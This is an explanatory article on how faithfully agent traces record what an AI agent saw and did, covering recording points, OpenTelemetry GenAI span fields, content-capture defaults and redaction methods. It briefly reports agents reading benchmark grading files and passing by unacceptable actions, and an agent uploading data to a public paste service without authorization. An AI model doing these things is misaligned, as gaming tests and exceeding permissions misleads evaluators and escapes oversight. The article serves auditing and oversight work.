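# How faithfully agent traces record what an AI agent saw and did

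## How an agent run becomes a trace

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task with tools. It calls a tool, for example to run a shell command, edit a file, search the web or query a database, then reads the result and chooses the next step. A program called the harness builds each input for the model, runs the tool calls and keeps the history. An agent trace is the stored record of the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results from one run. Tracing software usually arranges this record as a tree of spans. Each span records one operation, with a start, an end, attributes and usually a parent span.

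People who did not watch the run rely on the trace to know what happened. But separate code writes the trace, and it can differ from the run. The model may have read different text from what was logged. The agent may have acted where nothing was recording, and some records may be missing or out of order.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Once the user has typed a request, the same steps repeat:

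1. The harness builds a request with instructions, definitions of the available tools and a list of input items. Codex places several items ahead of the user's own message, including a description of the sandbox and its permissions, and the current working directory.
2. The provider's server turns the request into the model input, which is the full sequence of tokens (units of text, often part of a word) that the model processes in one call. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call.
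3. If the model returned a tool call, the harness runs it. The tool might be a shell command that prints a file.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the history and sends the longer list back for the next model call.

The loop ends when the model returns a message and no tool call. Codex resends the whole history with each model call, so every prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, and the provider can reuse earlier computation. This pattern breaks when the conversation passes a size threshold and earlier history is replaced with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

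Even here, the harness does not have everything that goes into or comes out of the model. The server sets the order of the system message, tool definitions and instructions at the start of the prompt, and it alone controls the system message's content. The server returns the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block. The harness sends the block back with the next request, but only the server can decrypt it.

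Formal descriptions of agents tend to ignore the difference between the trace and the model's input. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, defines the trace $\tau$ as the time-ordered record of reasoning, actions and observations. The agent then samples its next action: $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$. Here $g$ is the task goal and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The formula makes the next action depend on the goal and the whole recorded trace, but in a running system it depends on the model's input. The trace can substitute for that input only to the extent that the two match.

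### An example run

In this invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a web page whose date picker shows the wrong month. The agent makes 12 model calls. After call 3, the harness runs the project's tests with a shell command. After call 5, it queries a documentation server, a separate program that looks up pages about the date library. After call 7, it takes a screenshot of the web page and includes the image in the input to call 8. By then the history is long, so after call 8 the harness compacts it, and call 9 starts from a summary. Call 12 returns a closing message to the developer.

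### Recording points and the recording boundary

Instrumentation is the code that creates records while the agent runs. It can sit in several places, each with its own recording boundary, the line beyond which it captures nothing.

The closest place is the harness itself, or the client library it uses to call the model. In *AgentTrace*, AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) propose a structured logging framework that works at this level. Their Python package wraps the agent's public methods, so that each call produces one record when it starts and another when it completes or fails. The package sorts records into three "surfaces": operational (method calls and their timing), cognitive (exchanges with the model and its reasoning text) and contextual (traffic with databases, web services and files). It can export them through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software. AlSayyad and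 colleagues require every record to have four properties: fidelity to the agent's internal and external behavior, causality (which they explain as temporal fidelity), and two that concern format.

The wrapper stores summaries of arguments and results, which is hard to reconcile with the fidelity requirement. It can also change the run. When a completion contains a marked reasoning segment, the wrapper removes and logs that segment, then returns the cleaned answer to the agent, which therefore works with different text than it would without logging. AlSayyad and colleagues report no measurements of overhead or of how well the records match real runs.

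A client-side record can be much fuller than that. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a research framework built on an open-source harness that logs the complete context before each model call and the serialized request sent to the provider. Researchers therefore don't have to infer from the final answer what the harness sent. However, the record still covers only instrumented code. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), it may miss the operations of generated scripts, native binaries and child processes that aren't instrumented.

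A network gateway is a program between the harness and the model provider that forwards requests and can log them. Cloudflare's *Logging* lists what a log entry can contain, including the prompt, response, provider, time, status, token usage, cost and duration. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* lists the request payload the gateway sends to the provider and the response payload it gets back. Because the gateway runs separately from the harness, its log can reveal differences between what the harness recorded and what it sent. The log shows local tool runs only as text in the next request. It omits requests that bypass the gateway and anything the provider adds to a request after receiving it.

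The inference server runs the model, so it has the full token sequence. A complete record made there would show exactly what the model read, but operators often have to enable it. vLLM, an open-source inference server, can export traces and accept a trace context from the client, meaning identifiers that link its spans to those of the harness. According to a forum answer, *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, recent versions log prompt text only at the most detailed log level, even with request logging on. NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software also records request payloads only if the operator enables that record type. With a commercial model, the provider owns the server and its logs, and the customer gets what the interface returns.

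Tool servers are separate programs that carry out tool calls for an agent, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. A tool server can log the request it received, the work it did and the reply it sent. It has no access to the model input, so its logs cannot show whether the harness shortened the reply before passing it to the model.

Recording in the operating system captures the programs that a tool call starts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it launches. The weakness of this method, according to *AgentSight* (2025), is that a list of system calls does not show what the agent was trying to do.

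In the example run, the five recording points would yield roughly the following, with content logging on.

| Recording point | The test command after call 3 | The documentation query after call 5 | The model input of call 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness or client library | The command and its output | The query and the reply | The messages that the harness assembled |
| Network gateway | The command in one response, the output in the next request | The same, as text in model traffic | The request as sent |
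| Inference server | As text in model traffic | As text in model traffic | The token sequence itself |
| Tool server | Nothing | The query, the lookup and the reply | Nothing |
| Operating system of the agent's machine | Every process, file and host involved | A connection to the server | Usually only encrypted traffic |

### Trace fidelity and its five failures

Trace fidelity is how closely a trace matches the model inputs, the actions and the order of the run. A comparison of the two can turn up five kinds of error. The trace may lack an event that took place, or contain one that did not. Where an event appears in both, the trace may have its content wrong, tie it to the wrong source or put it in the wrong position. The example run could supply one case of each:

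- Omission: the test command starts a helper program that downloads a package. The trace holds the command and no sign of the download.
- Alteration: the tests print 4,000 lines, and the harness passes only the last 200 to the model. The trace shows all 4,000 as the text that the model read.
- Invention: the harness answers the documentation query from a cache. The trace contains a completed request to the documentation server, which received nothing.
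- Wrong attribution: the provider serves call 10 with a different model from the one the harness requested. The trace credits the requested model with the output. Hagar's framework logs both the requested and the reported model name for this reason.
- Wrong order: the documentation server's clock runs two seconds slow. The trace puts the query before the model call that asked for it.

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. A reply can't come before its request, so a careful reader can catch that error from the trace alone. The altered test output looks like any other test output, and the missing download has no record in the trace.

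### Who relies on traces, and for what

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around language models, lists debugging, compliance auditing and post-incident analysis as uses of execution traces. Evaluators, who test agents and publish scores, are also a large group of trace readers.

Developers want to find the step that went wrong, so attributing a failure to the wrong step is the most harmful error for them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents whose traces let its builders connect a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call behind it. But each agent writes its own log, so developers must join the logs to follow a request across agents. If they join them incorrectly, they can end up repairing the wrong component. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*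 (2026), storing and retrieving long runs with enough fidelity for debugging is an open research problem.

Evaluators need the trace to explain a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or a fail cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. An agent may pass because it found the answer online, or fail because a tool was missing. It may also reach the right result by taking an action that nobody would accept in real use.

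Their case study is the airline part of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent acts as a customer service representative for a simulated customer. From the logs, they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading faults. Without those 25 tasks, the share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times out of five, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise was to be expected, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average. The error count depends on their manual check of each task, and a separate review by Amazon AGI agreed with that check on 41 of the 50 tasks.

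Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log reading. The first is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that only real-world results matter. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict behavior elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test predicts little. The third is that log reading is expensive and the language models that do it are unreliable. They reply that spotting a given behavior in a transcript is easier than performing a long task, and cheaper than more runs. Their own figures only partly support this last reply. Measured against the manual review, GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks, but about a third of the tasks it flagged were sound.

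Bühler and colleagues also found system-level evidence consistent with their main argument. Among tasks that an agent had passed in all three of its runs, 18% contained activity unrelated to the task and 7% contained reads of the benchmark's grading files.

All of this assumes that the log records the whole run. Kirgis and colleagues include coverage among their principles, meaning that the harness must not leave out significant parts of the agent's trajectory. They also concede that "reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be non-trivial", because the benchmark, the harness and the provider each contribute part of the input. For an evaluator, then, the most damaging errors are omissions from the model's input and changes to it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. Error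 messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers discovered this only later. If the trace had left out the error text, the problem would have stayed hidden.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) shows how much the difference between what a tool produced and what the agent read can matter. Its agents ran simulations to answer numerical questions, and the paper analyzes their accuracy using three rates. The rate $p$ is how often one of the agent's simulations printed the correct value, $s$ is how often the agent then saw that value, and $c$ is how often it then gave the matching answer. Accuracy equals $psc$ plus the share of answers that were correct without the agent having seen the value. If a trace stored the full tool output when the model had received a shortened version, an evaluator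 would count some failures to see the value as failures to use it, and would blame the model for a fault in the harness.

Incident investigators ask what an agent did, when, and on whose instruction. Bühler and colleagues cite a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent uploaded correct data it already had on its own machine to a public paste service, without authorization, to get a web address it could cite. In such a case, omission is the worst error because a reader easily takes a missing record for proof that nothing happened. Recording events in the wrong order is almost as bad because it can make a response look like a cause. Investigators also have a reason to distrust the agent's own reports that developers seldom have, since a record that depends on those reports is good evidence only while the agent cooperates.

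### The order of checks

A reader who has to decide how far to trust a trace can work through these checks in order:

1. Establish what the record claims to hold. Find out which recording points produced it, what the operators chose to leave out, and whether sampling, size limits or expiry removed anything.
2. Establish what the model read at the calls that matter, including text that the harness or the provider added, history that compaction removed, and images or documents that changed form on the way.
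3. Establish what the agent and its tools did, with attention to tool servers, the provider's own machines and programs that a tool call started.
4. Check the order of events, and which clock each timestamp came from.
5. Test the result against evidence from outside the trace, such as the provider's token counts, bills or a replay of the run.
6. Estimate what is still missing, and limit the conclusion to what the remaining record supports.

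The first check must come before the others because they depend on it. If the trace of the example run shows no download during the tests, the reader can take that as evidence that none happened only if they know the instrumentation would have recorded one.

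## What a standard OpenTelemetry agent span records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes a common format for traces, libraries that write traces in that format, and a protocol (OTLP) for sending them from a program to a storage system. Its generative-AI semantic conventions define standard field names and meanings for language models and agents. For example, instrumentation that follows the conventions stores the name of the requested model under `gen_ai.request.model`, where any analysis tool that knows the conventions can find it.

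Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that two teams can send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. Shared field names reduce that problem, but a record can still be incomplete because a span exists only where instrumentation created it, and the conventions leave many of its fields optional.

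### Requirement levels

Every field has one of four requirement levels, which specify when instrumentation should record it. The level also determines what a reader can infer if the field is missing.

| Level | When the instrumentation records the field | What a missing field suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | The instrumentation does not follow the conventions |
| Conditionally Required | Whenever a stated condition holds, such as "if the operation ended in an error" | The condition did not hold, or the instrumentation is faulty |
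| Recommended | By default, if the value is easy to obtain | Very little |
| Opt-In | Only if the user turns it on | Nothing about the run |

Within the definitions, "must" is binding, "should" allows exceptions for a good reason, and "may" leaves the choice to the developer.

OpenTelemetry defines the spans for model calls and tool executions in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and the span for running an agent in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The next table sorts the fields of these spans by level, as of about version 1.40. It omits the prefix `gen_ai.`, which every field has except `error.type` and the two server fields.

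| Level | Model call | Agent invocation | Tool execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | `operation.name`, `provider.name` | The same | `operation.name` |
| Conditionally Required | `request.model`, `conversation.id`, `output.type`, `request.choice.count`, `request.seed`, `error.type`, `server.port` | The same, plus `agent.id`, `agent.name`, `agent.description`, `agent.version`, `data_source.id` | `error.type` |
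| Recommended | Sampling settings such as `request.temperature`; `request.max_tokens`; `response.id`, `response.model`, `response.finish_reasons`; token counts; `server.address` | Nearly the same | `tool.name`, `tool.call.id`, `tool.description`, `tool.type` |
| Opt-In | `system_instructions`, `input.messages`, `output.messages`, `tool.definitions` | The same | `tool.call.arguments`, `tool.call.result` |

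A model-call span with nothing but an operation name, a provider name and a model name can therefore conform to the conventions.

### The model-call span

The operation name gives the type of call, usually `chat`. OpenTelemetry requires the provider name, but asks only for the instrumentation's "best knowledge" and warns that the value may differ from the actual provider. Many hosting platforms accept requests through OpenAI's client library, so instrumentation attached to that library can record `openai` when another company runs the model.

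The model names and the server address may help identify the real system. `gen_ai.response.model` is meant to hold the exact name of the model that answered, but client-side instrumentation can only copy the name returned in the response. In the example run, the provider serves call 10 with a different model, and the switch appears in this field only if the provider reports it.

The conversation identifier is Conditionally Required "when available". It is available when a framework manages the conversation history or a service stores it. If an application keeps its own history, its developers may have to add an identifier, and without one a reader has to use other identifiers to group the calls of a long session.

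`gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include every type of input token, including cached tokens. The separate cache fields are parts of this total, so adding them to it counts the same tokens twice. Instrumentation should make a best effort to fill the field, using the provider's total if there is one and otherwise adding up the types. If a provider lists 2,000 new tokens and 28,000 cached ones, the field should read 30,000, but instrumentation that copies only the first number records 2,000. The OpenTelemetry conventions also define a usage metric for dashboards, which must report billable tokens when a system reports both used and billable ones. A dashboard and the spans behind it can therefore show different totals even though both follow the conventions.

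The four Opt-In fields hold the content of the call, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default, mainly because of privacy and size. The one strict rule for `gen_ai.input.messages` is that messages must appear in the order the harness sent them. Instrumentations may let users filter or truncate the messages, and may cut the text inside a message while keeping its JSON structure. The shortened message still looks well formed, and the span has no standard field to mark the cut, so messages in the correct order may still be incomplete.

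System instructions go in their own field if the provider's interface accepts them separately from the chat history, and among the input messages if it doesn't. Tool definitions have a third field. OpenTelemetry at first advised against filling it by default because the definitions can be large. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of fields, now advises only against recording the definitions' optional properties by default. A trace that follows this advice may name a tool but omit some of what the model read about it.

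For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content outside the trace and putting a reference to it on the span. An operator can do this with a hook, a piece of code that receives the messages, uploads them and may also change them. If the span also records content, it should record the version the hook returned, so a trace can contain text that the harness never sent. OpenTelemetry has not settled how a span should refer to uploaded content and has only a to-do note on it.

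Content can also go into an opt-in event, `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details`, which operators can store independently of the trace. Wang notes that not every programming language supports such events yet. If a span contains no messages, the operators may have stored them elsewhere.

### Agent and tool spans

An `invoke_agent` span covers a run of an agent, and the spans for its model calls and tools are normally its children. It records the agent's name, identifier, description and version, and any data source the agent uses. The span's kind is `INTERNAL` if the agent runs in the same process as its caller, as with LangChain, and `CLIENT` if the agent is a remote service. The caller may have no other record of what a remote agent did. A separate `create_agent` span records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service.

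The agent span uses the same content and token fields as the model-call span, but their definitions fit it poorly. `gen_ai.input.messages` means the chat history sent to the model, but the example run has 12 model calls, each with its own history. OpenTelemetry does not specify which history belongs on the agent span, or whether the span's token count should be the total for all 12 calls. If it is the total, a reader who adds up the counts on every span gets twice the real usage.

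An `execute_tool` span records one tool call. Its type field distinguishes functions the client runs, extensions that run on the agent's side, and data stores the agent queries. The call identifier links the span to the model output that requested the tool, but it is only Recommended. The arguments and the result are Opt-In fields, so the span omits them by default.

OpenTelemetry defines the result field for successful executions. When a call fails, the span records an error class such as `timeout` but has no generative-AI field for the error text the agent then read. That text appears only in the input messages of the next model call, if the instrumentation captured them. In the AgentHarm case, a trace that recorded tool results but not input messages could have left out the error messages that hinted at a test.

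If a tool span is missing, the tool may not have run, or it may have run without being recorded. OpenTelemetry asks instrumentations to record tool executions where they can, and it encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic instrumentation does not cover. If content capture is on, the reader can look for the tool request and its result in the surrounding model calls.

In version 1.39, OpenTelemetry added separate conventions for tools behind an MCP server. They define a client span on the agent's side and a server span in the tool server. The client sends its trace context with the request, so both spans join the same trace. Wang also lists tool-related fields and two metrics for operation duration, one measured by the client and one by the server.

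In the example run, the documentation query after call 5 could produce three spans: an `execute_tool` span, an MCP client span and an MCP server span. A reader who counts spans might mistake them for three queries. If the documentation server has no instrumentation, the server span is missing, and the trace shows only that the harness sent a query and got a reply.

### One call written out

Call 9 of the example run is the first after the compaction. Suppose the developer's company sends its model traffic through its own gateway, and the harness reaches that gateway with OpenAI's client library. With default settings, the span for call 9 could look like this (all values are invented):

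```text
name     chat coder-large
kind     CLIENT
parent   invoke_agent web-fixer
start    14:07:31.204
end      14:07:38.911

gen_ai.operation.name                  chat
gen_ai.provider.name                   openai
gen_ai.request.model                   coder-large
gen_ai.request.max_tokens              8000
gen_ai.response.model                  coder-large-0914
gen_ai.response.id                     resp_09c1
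gen_ai.response.finish_reasons         ["tool_call"]
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens              6150
gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens   4096
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens             212
server.address                         llm-gateway.example.com
server.port                            443
```

The reader learns that the call took 7.7 seconds, used 6,150 input tokens and ended with a request for a tool. They still cannot know:

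- What the harness sent, or what the model asked the tool to do. The tool's name may appear on a separate tool span, but its arguments are off by default too.
- That the input now starts from a summary. If call 8 had 61,000 input tokens, the drop is a hint, but a fresh conversation would produce the same pattern.
- Which company ran the model. The value `openai` reflects the client library, and the address belongs to the gateway.
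- Whether the harness set a temperature. The field is Recommended, so the instrumentation may have left it out.

With content capture on, the same span gains three fields:

| Field | Value in call 9 |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | One text part with the harness's instructions for coding tasks |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | One message with the role `user`, whose text begins "Summary of the work so far: the date picker counts months from 0" |
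| `gen_ai.output.messages` | One message with a call to the tool `edit_file`, including the file path and the new code |

Now the reader can follow the edit and the reason for it. Several things remain unknown:

- Whether the summary is complete. The instrumentation may have truncated it, or a hook may have changed it.
- What the summary left out, and which program or model wrote it. The role `user` could suggest that the developer typed it.
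- Which other tools the model could have chosen, because tool definitions may need a setting of their own.
- What the gateway or the provider added to the request, and how the inference server arranged the instructions, tools and messages into one sequence of tokens.

### Versions and the move to a new repository

The fields on a span also depend on which version of the conventions the instrumentation follows. Greptime (2026), a database company, compiled the changes from version 1.37 to 1.41. The main changes affect comparisons between traces.

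| Version | Change | Effect when comparing traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` | A search for the new name misses older spans |
| 1.38 | Fields for tool definitions and the details of tool calls | Older spans have no standard place for them |
| 1.39 | MCP conventions | Older traces may show an MCP call only as a general tool call |
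| 1.40 | Cache token fields, and guidance on counting Anthropic's input tokens | Older input counts may leave out cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Count of reasoning tokens; workflow spans; separate spans for remote and local agents | The same agent run can have a different set of spans |

Before version 1.37, instrumentations could write a separate event for every message. According to Greptime, long conversations therefore produced many small events that were hard to search and connect. Some values changed along with the field names. For example, OpenTelemetry lists the provider xAI as `xai` under the old field and as `x_ai` under the new one. The remote agent span in the later edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* no longer includes the response identifier or the name of the model that responded.

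An early edition, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any instrumentation that could capture prompts to let users turn capture off. Under the later text, capture is off unless users turn it on. An older span without prompts may therefore mean that the operator turned capture off, while a newer one may only mean that nobody changed the default.

Upgrading a library does not necessarily change the format of its traces. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing instrumentations that use version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions should keep writing their old format by default. Users get the newest format that the instrumentation supports by setting the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to a list that includes `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Two machines with the same library can therefore record the same kind of run differently if only one has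 the variable set. An evaluator who searches both machines' traces for `gen_ai.provider.name` could wrongly conclude that one machine made no model calls.

On May 5, 2026, OpenTelemetry created a separate repository, `open-telemetry/semantic-conventions-genai`, for its generative-AI, MCP and provider-specific conventions (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Wang dates their move out of the main collection to June, with version 1.42.0 of that collection. The main collection now lists the old definitions as deprecated only because they have moved.

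Wang reports that, as of August 21, the new repository had no official release and still listed the conventions' status as Development, which means they can change. OpenTelemetry's front page for the repository also has a "TODO" in place of a schema URL, an address that telemetry can carry to identify which version of the conventions it follows. Until the repository provides one, operators have to record the instrumentation's version and settings themselves for every trace. Wang advises them to treat the fields they emit as a versioned interface and to test that interface against the storage system.

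OpenTelemetry's list of the fields that moved contains none for compaction. Wang's August overview of the new repository includes planning and memory operations, but not compaction. Unless the repository has added a field since, a harness must define its own to mark the compaction after call 8, and other tools will not be able to interpret it.

### Other span formats

Even tools that use OpenTelemetry's protocol may follow other conventions for naming what they record. OpenInference, from the observability company Arize, has its own span kinds for AI operations. According to prompts2process' *GenAI Semantic Conventions*, OpenInference stores an operation's input under `input.value` and its output under `output.value`, with structured chat messages in `llm.input_messages` and `llm.output_messages`.

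Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* explains that the company's Arize AX platform converts spans with `gen_ai.` fields to OpenInference when it receives them. A reader there sees a converted version of the span that the instrumentation wrote. If a value looks wrong, they need the original export to tell whether the error came from the recording or the conversion.

TrueFoundry's gateway writes standard fields and adds its own, including `tfy.input` and `tfy.output` for content. Wang describes a setting that removes these two fields and a shortened copy of the input from exported spans but keeps token counts, timing and model details. He advises teams to review any other fields they emit, since the setting removes only those three. TrueFoundry's separate agent harness, TrueForge, has events for approvals, but OpenTelemetry's list has no field for them. Converting these events to the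 standard fields alone would lose the record that someone had approved an action.

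## Prompts and results left out for privacy

When a span has no prompts or tool results, usually whoever set up the recording decided not to keep the text or left a default in place. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because recording it can raise storage costs and conflict with regulations. The text may also need tighter access rules than the timing and error data, since an engineer looking for slow calls doesn't need to read customers' messages.

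Operators who want to keep the content can put it on the spans or store it outside the trace with a reference on the span. Putting it on the spans suits systems, such as test environments, where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules that apply. Storing it outside the trace lets operators control access to it separately. An upload hook should work independently of the switches that put content on spans, so the full text may exist even when those switches are off.

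### Defaults in common agent software

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports no telemetry to its users' systems until someone configures it, and Anthropic provides a separate switch for each kind of content. By contrast, tracing in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, is normally on by default and includes tool calls and their outputs, according to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*. Codex is closer to Claude Code, with both export and prompt text listed as off by default in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

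| Software | Setting | Default | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Off; length only | The text of the user's prompts |
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | Same as the setting above | The text of the model's responses |
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Off | Commands, file paths and other arguments; names of user-configured tools; full error messages |
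| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Off | File contents, command output, and results from web and MCP tools, on trace spans |
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Off | Whole requests and responses, without the model's extended thinking |
| Agents SDK | `trace_include_sensitive_data` | On | Inputs and outputs of model calls and function tools |
| Agents SDK | `trace_include_sensitive_audio_data` | On | Input and output audio |
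| Codex | `log_user_prompt` | Off; length only | The text of the user's prompts |

Suppose the agent in the example run is Claude Code, with event export on and every content switch off. Claude Code then records the documentation query after call 5 as an event with the tool name `mcp_tool`, the duration, whether the call succeeded, and the input and result sizes in bytes. The reader can tell that a query took place and how much text came back, but not what the agent asked. They also can't tell which server answered, because every user-configured MCP tool appears under the same placeholder name.

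It is also easy to miss which content each switch controls. `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` records nothing for a tool call that raises an error, so an operator who wants the error message has to turn on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` as well. In Codex, tool-result events include a snippet of the output, which the prompt setting doesn't control.

Whether a trace includes prompts and results by default can depend on the tracing library and its version. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* describes a package that records prompts and completions by default, contrary to OpenTelemetry's advice. Sentry, an error-monitoring company, also collects this text by default in its current agent integrations. Before version 3.0 of its Python library, Sentry treated the text as personal data and left it out unless the developer chose to include it. A developer who upgrades the library can therefore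 start recording this text without changing any settings.

A typo in a setting can also keep content out of a trace. The code that OpenAI (2025) added to the Agents SDK reads the default for sensitive data from an environment variable and accepts only `1`, `true`, `yes` and `on` as positive values. If an operator types `ture`, the library leaves content out of the trace without raising an error. A value set in the program overrides the variable, so an investigator needs both the environment and the code to tell which setting applied.

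### Content that remains with capture off

Turning a setting off may leave copies of the text in other fields. The user lp-peg reported in *User prompts included in api_request logs despite logPrompts=false* that Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, still wrote prompts into its request log as part of the conversation history. The sample entry dates from February 2026. The user panilya reported a similar gap in the Agents SDK when one agent called another as a tool, in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*. These are individual bug reports and later versions may behave differently, but both are reasons to test a setting with a recognizable dummy value before relying on it.

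Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* documents a setting that removes user trace data but deliberately keeps the keys of data-store operations and the full message and traceback of every error. A key such as `customer/48213907` identifies a person by itself, and an error message can repeat the input that caused it.

The provider may also have its own copy. A developer in the forum thread *Sensitive data in logs* turned off the Agents SDK's logging of model and tool data, then found the content in the logs on OpenAI's dashboard. This is probably because the switches control logging on the developer's machine, while the dashboard shows requests that OpenAI received. The provider's copy may be the only remaining record of a prompt for someone investigating an incident.

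### Where redaction happens

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive values in text that the instrumentation has already captured. It can happen at four points between the agent and the reader.

| Place | Who receives the original | What an investigator may still find |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No system outside the application | Copies outside the trace, such as local session files and provider logs |
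| Collector | The collector | The same copies, and any pipeline without the redaction rule |
| Storage | The collector and the storage operator | The same copies, and any backup made before redaction |
| Viewer | Every system up to the viewer | The complete original, given permission |

Redacting text in the application exposes it to the fewest people. Databricks shows how to do this in MLflow, an open-source tool for tracing and managing models, using a function that edits each span before export. Its short example replaces e-mail addresses in one input field. An address in another field or in the output is exported unchanged, so a real agent needs a filter that searches the whole span. A longer example on the same site masks bank account numbers in every message and tool-call field of an agent's tool spans.

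When telemetry omits text, the application may still keep the original locally. Claude Code stores a transcript of each session, and its telemetry events carry identifiers that match entries in that transcript. An investigator with access to the machine can use these identifiers to recover the omitted text if the transcript still exists. Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so the matching may need adjustment.

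A collector is a program that receives telemetry from many applications and forwards it to storage. One rule in the collector can remove prompts for a whole company, but a rule that deletes fields by name must list every field that contains the prompt. Claude Code's prompt events carry the same text in `prompt` and, since version 2.1.287, in `prompt_text`. A company whose older rule deletes only `prompt` would begin storing prompts after the upgrade. The trace span has a third copy in `user_prompt`.

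Privacy rules applied at storage take effect only after the vendor has received the original data. Sentry's *Data Privacy* describes server-side scrubbing that replaces five types of value in agent data: e-mail addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers, and bearer tokens, which grant access to whoever holds them. The scrubbing leaves the rest of the text intact so that conversations remain readable.

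Redaction in the viewer only hides text on the screen. The full text remains in storage, where an authorized investigator can read it, but so can an intruder who gains access.

### What each redaction method preserves

An operator can delete a value, replace it with a placeholder that shows its type, replace it with a keyed hash, or encrypt it. A hash function turns a value into a short code, and the same value always gives the same code. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key $k$. With HMAC, the standard construction for keyed hashes, the code for a value $v$ is $t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(v)$, and nobody can compute $t$ from $v$ without the key. Anyone who has the decryption key can recover an encrypted value.

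| Method | Was a value there? | Are two values the same? | Does it match a suspected value? | What was the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Lost |
| Typed placeholder | Yes, and its type | Unknown | Unknown | Lost |
| Keyed hash | Yes | Yes or no, under one key | With the key | Only by guessing, with the key |
| Encryption | Yes | Usually only after decryption | After decryption | With the key |

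Most encryption adds randomness, so the same account number gives a different result each time. Deterministic encryption and keyed hashes give the same result each time, which allows comparison but also lets anyone who sees the results tell which records contain the same account number.

Whether a trace replaces private data with a placeholder or a keyed hash can determine what an investigation finds. In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund. The agent looks up the customer's account, then sends the refund to another account because it swapped two digits of the account number.

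| Version of the trace | `get_account` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `48213907` | `48213970` |
| Typed placeholder | `[ACCOUNT]` | `[ACCOUNT]` |
| Keyed hash | `acct:7be1f04c` | `acct:d2903a5e` |

With placeholders, the trace looks like a correct refund. The hashes show that the two calls used different accounts, without revealing either number. To find out which call was wrong, the investigator takes the customer's account number from the shop's records and asks the key holder for its hash. The result, `acct:7be1f04c`, matches the hash in the lookup, so the refund went to the wrong account.

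Two hashes of the same account number match only if the number was formatted the same way and hashed with the same key. `4821-3907` and `48213907` give different hashes, so the software has to put values into one format first. The record should also identify the key, so that readers know which hashes can be compared. If the hashes are short, different accounts can get the same one. Eight hexadecimal characters allow about 4.3 billion hashes, and among 100,000 accounts roughly one pair would share a hash by chance. With 32 characters the risk is negligible.

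If a trace replaces a short value with a hash made without a key, anyone with the trace can recover the value by guessing. An eight-digit account number has $10^8$ possibilities. At 10 million hashes per second, an attacker can hash them all in 10 seconds and look for the match in the trace. Adding a known prefix, called a salt, to every value stops attackers from using tables computed in advance but leaves the same $10^8$ guesses. Hashing with a secret 256-bit key prevents the attack, unless the attacker can submit chosen account numbers to the system and read the resulting hashes.

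Claude Code's telemetry can include an unkeyed hash of a company's managed settings, which lets administrators check that machines have the same policy. Claude Code sends this hash only if administrators opt in, because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses. By default, it replaces the names of third-party plugins with `third-party` but sends a hash of each plugin's name and marketplace, so that administrators can count different plugins. Anthropic doesn't mention a key for this second hash. Without one, someone could identify many of the plugins from a list of public plugin names.

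### Errors in automatic detection

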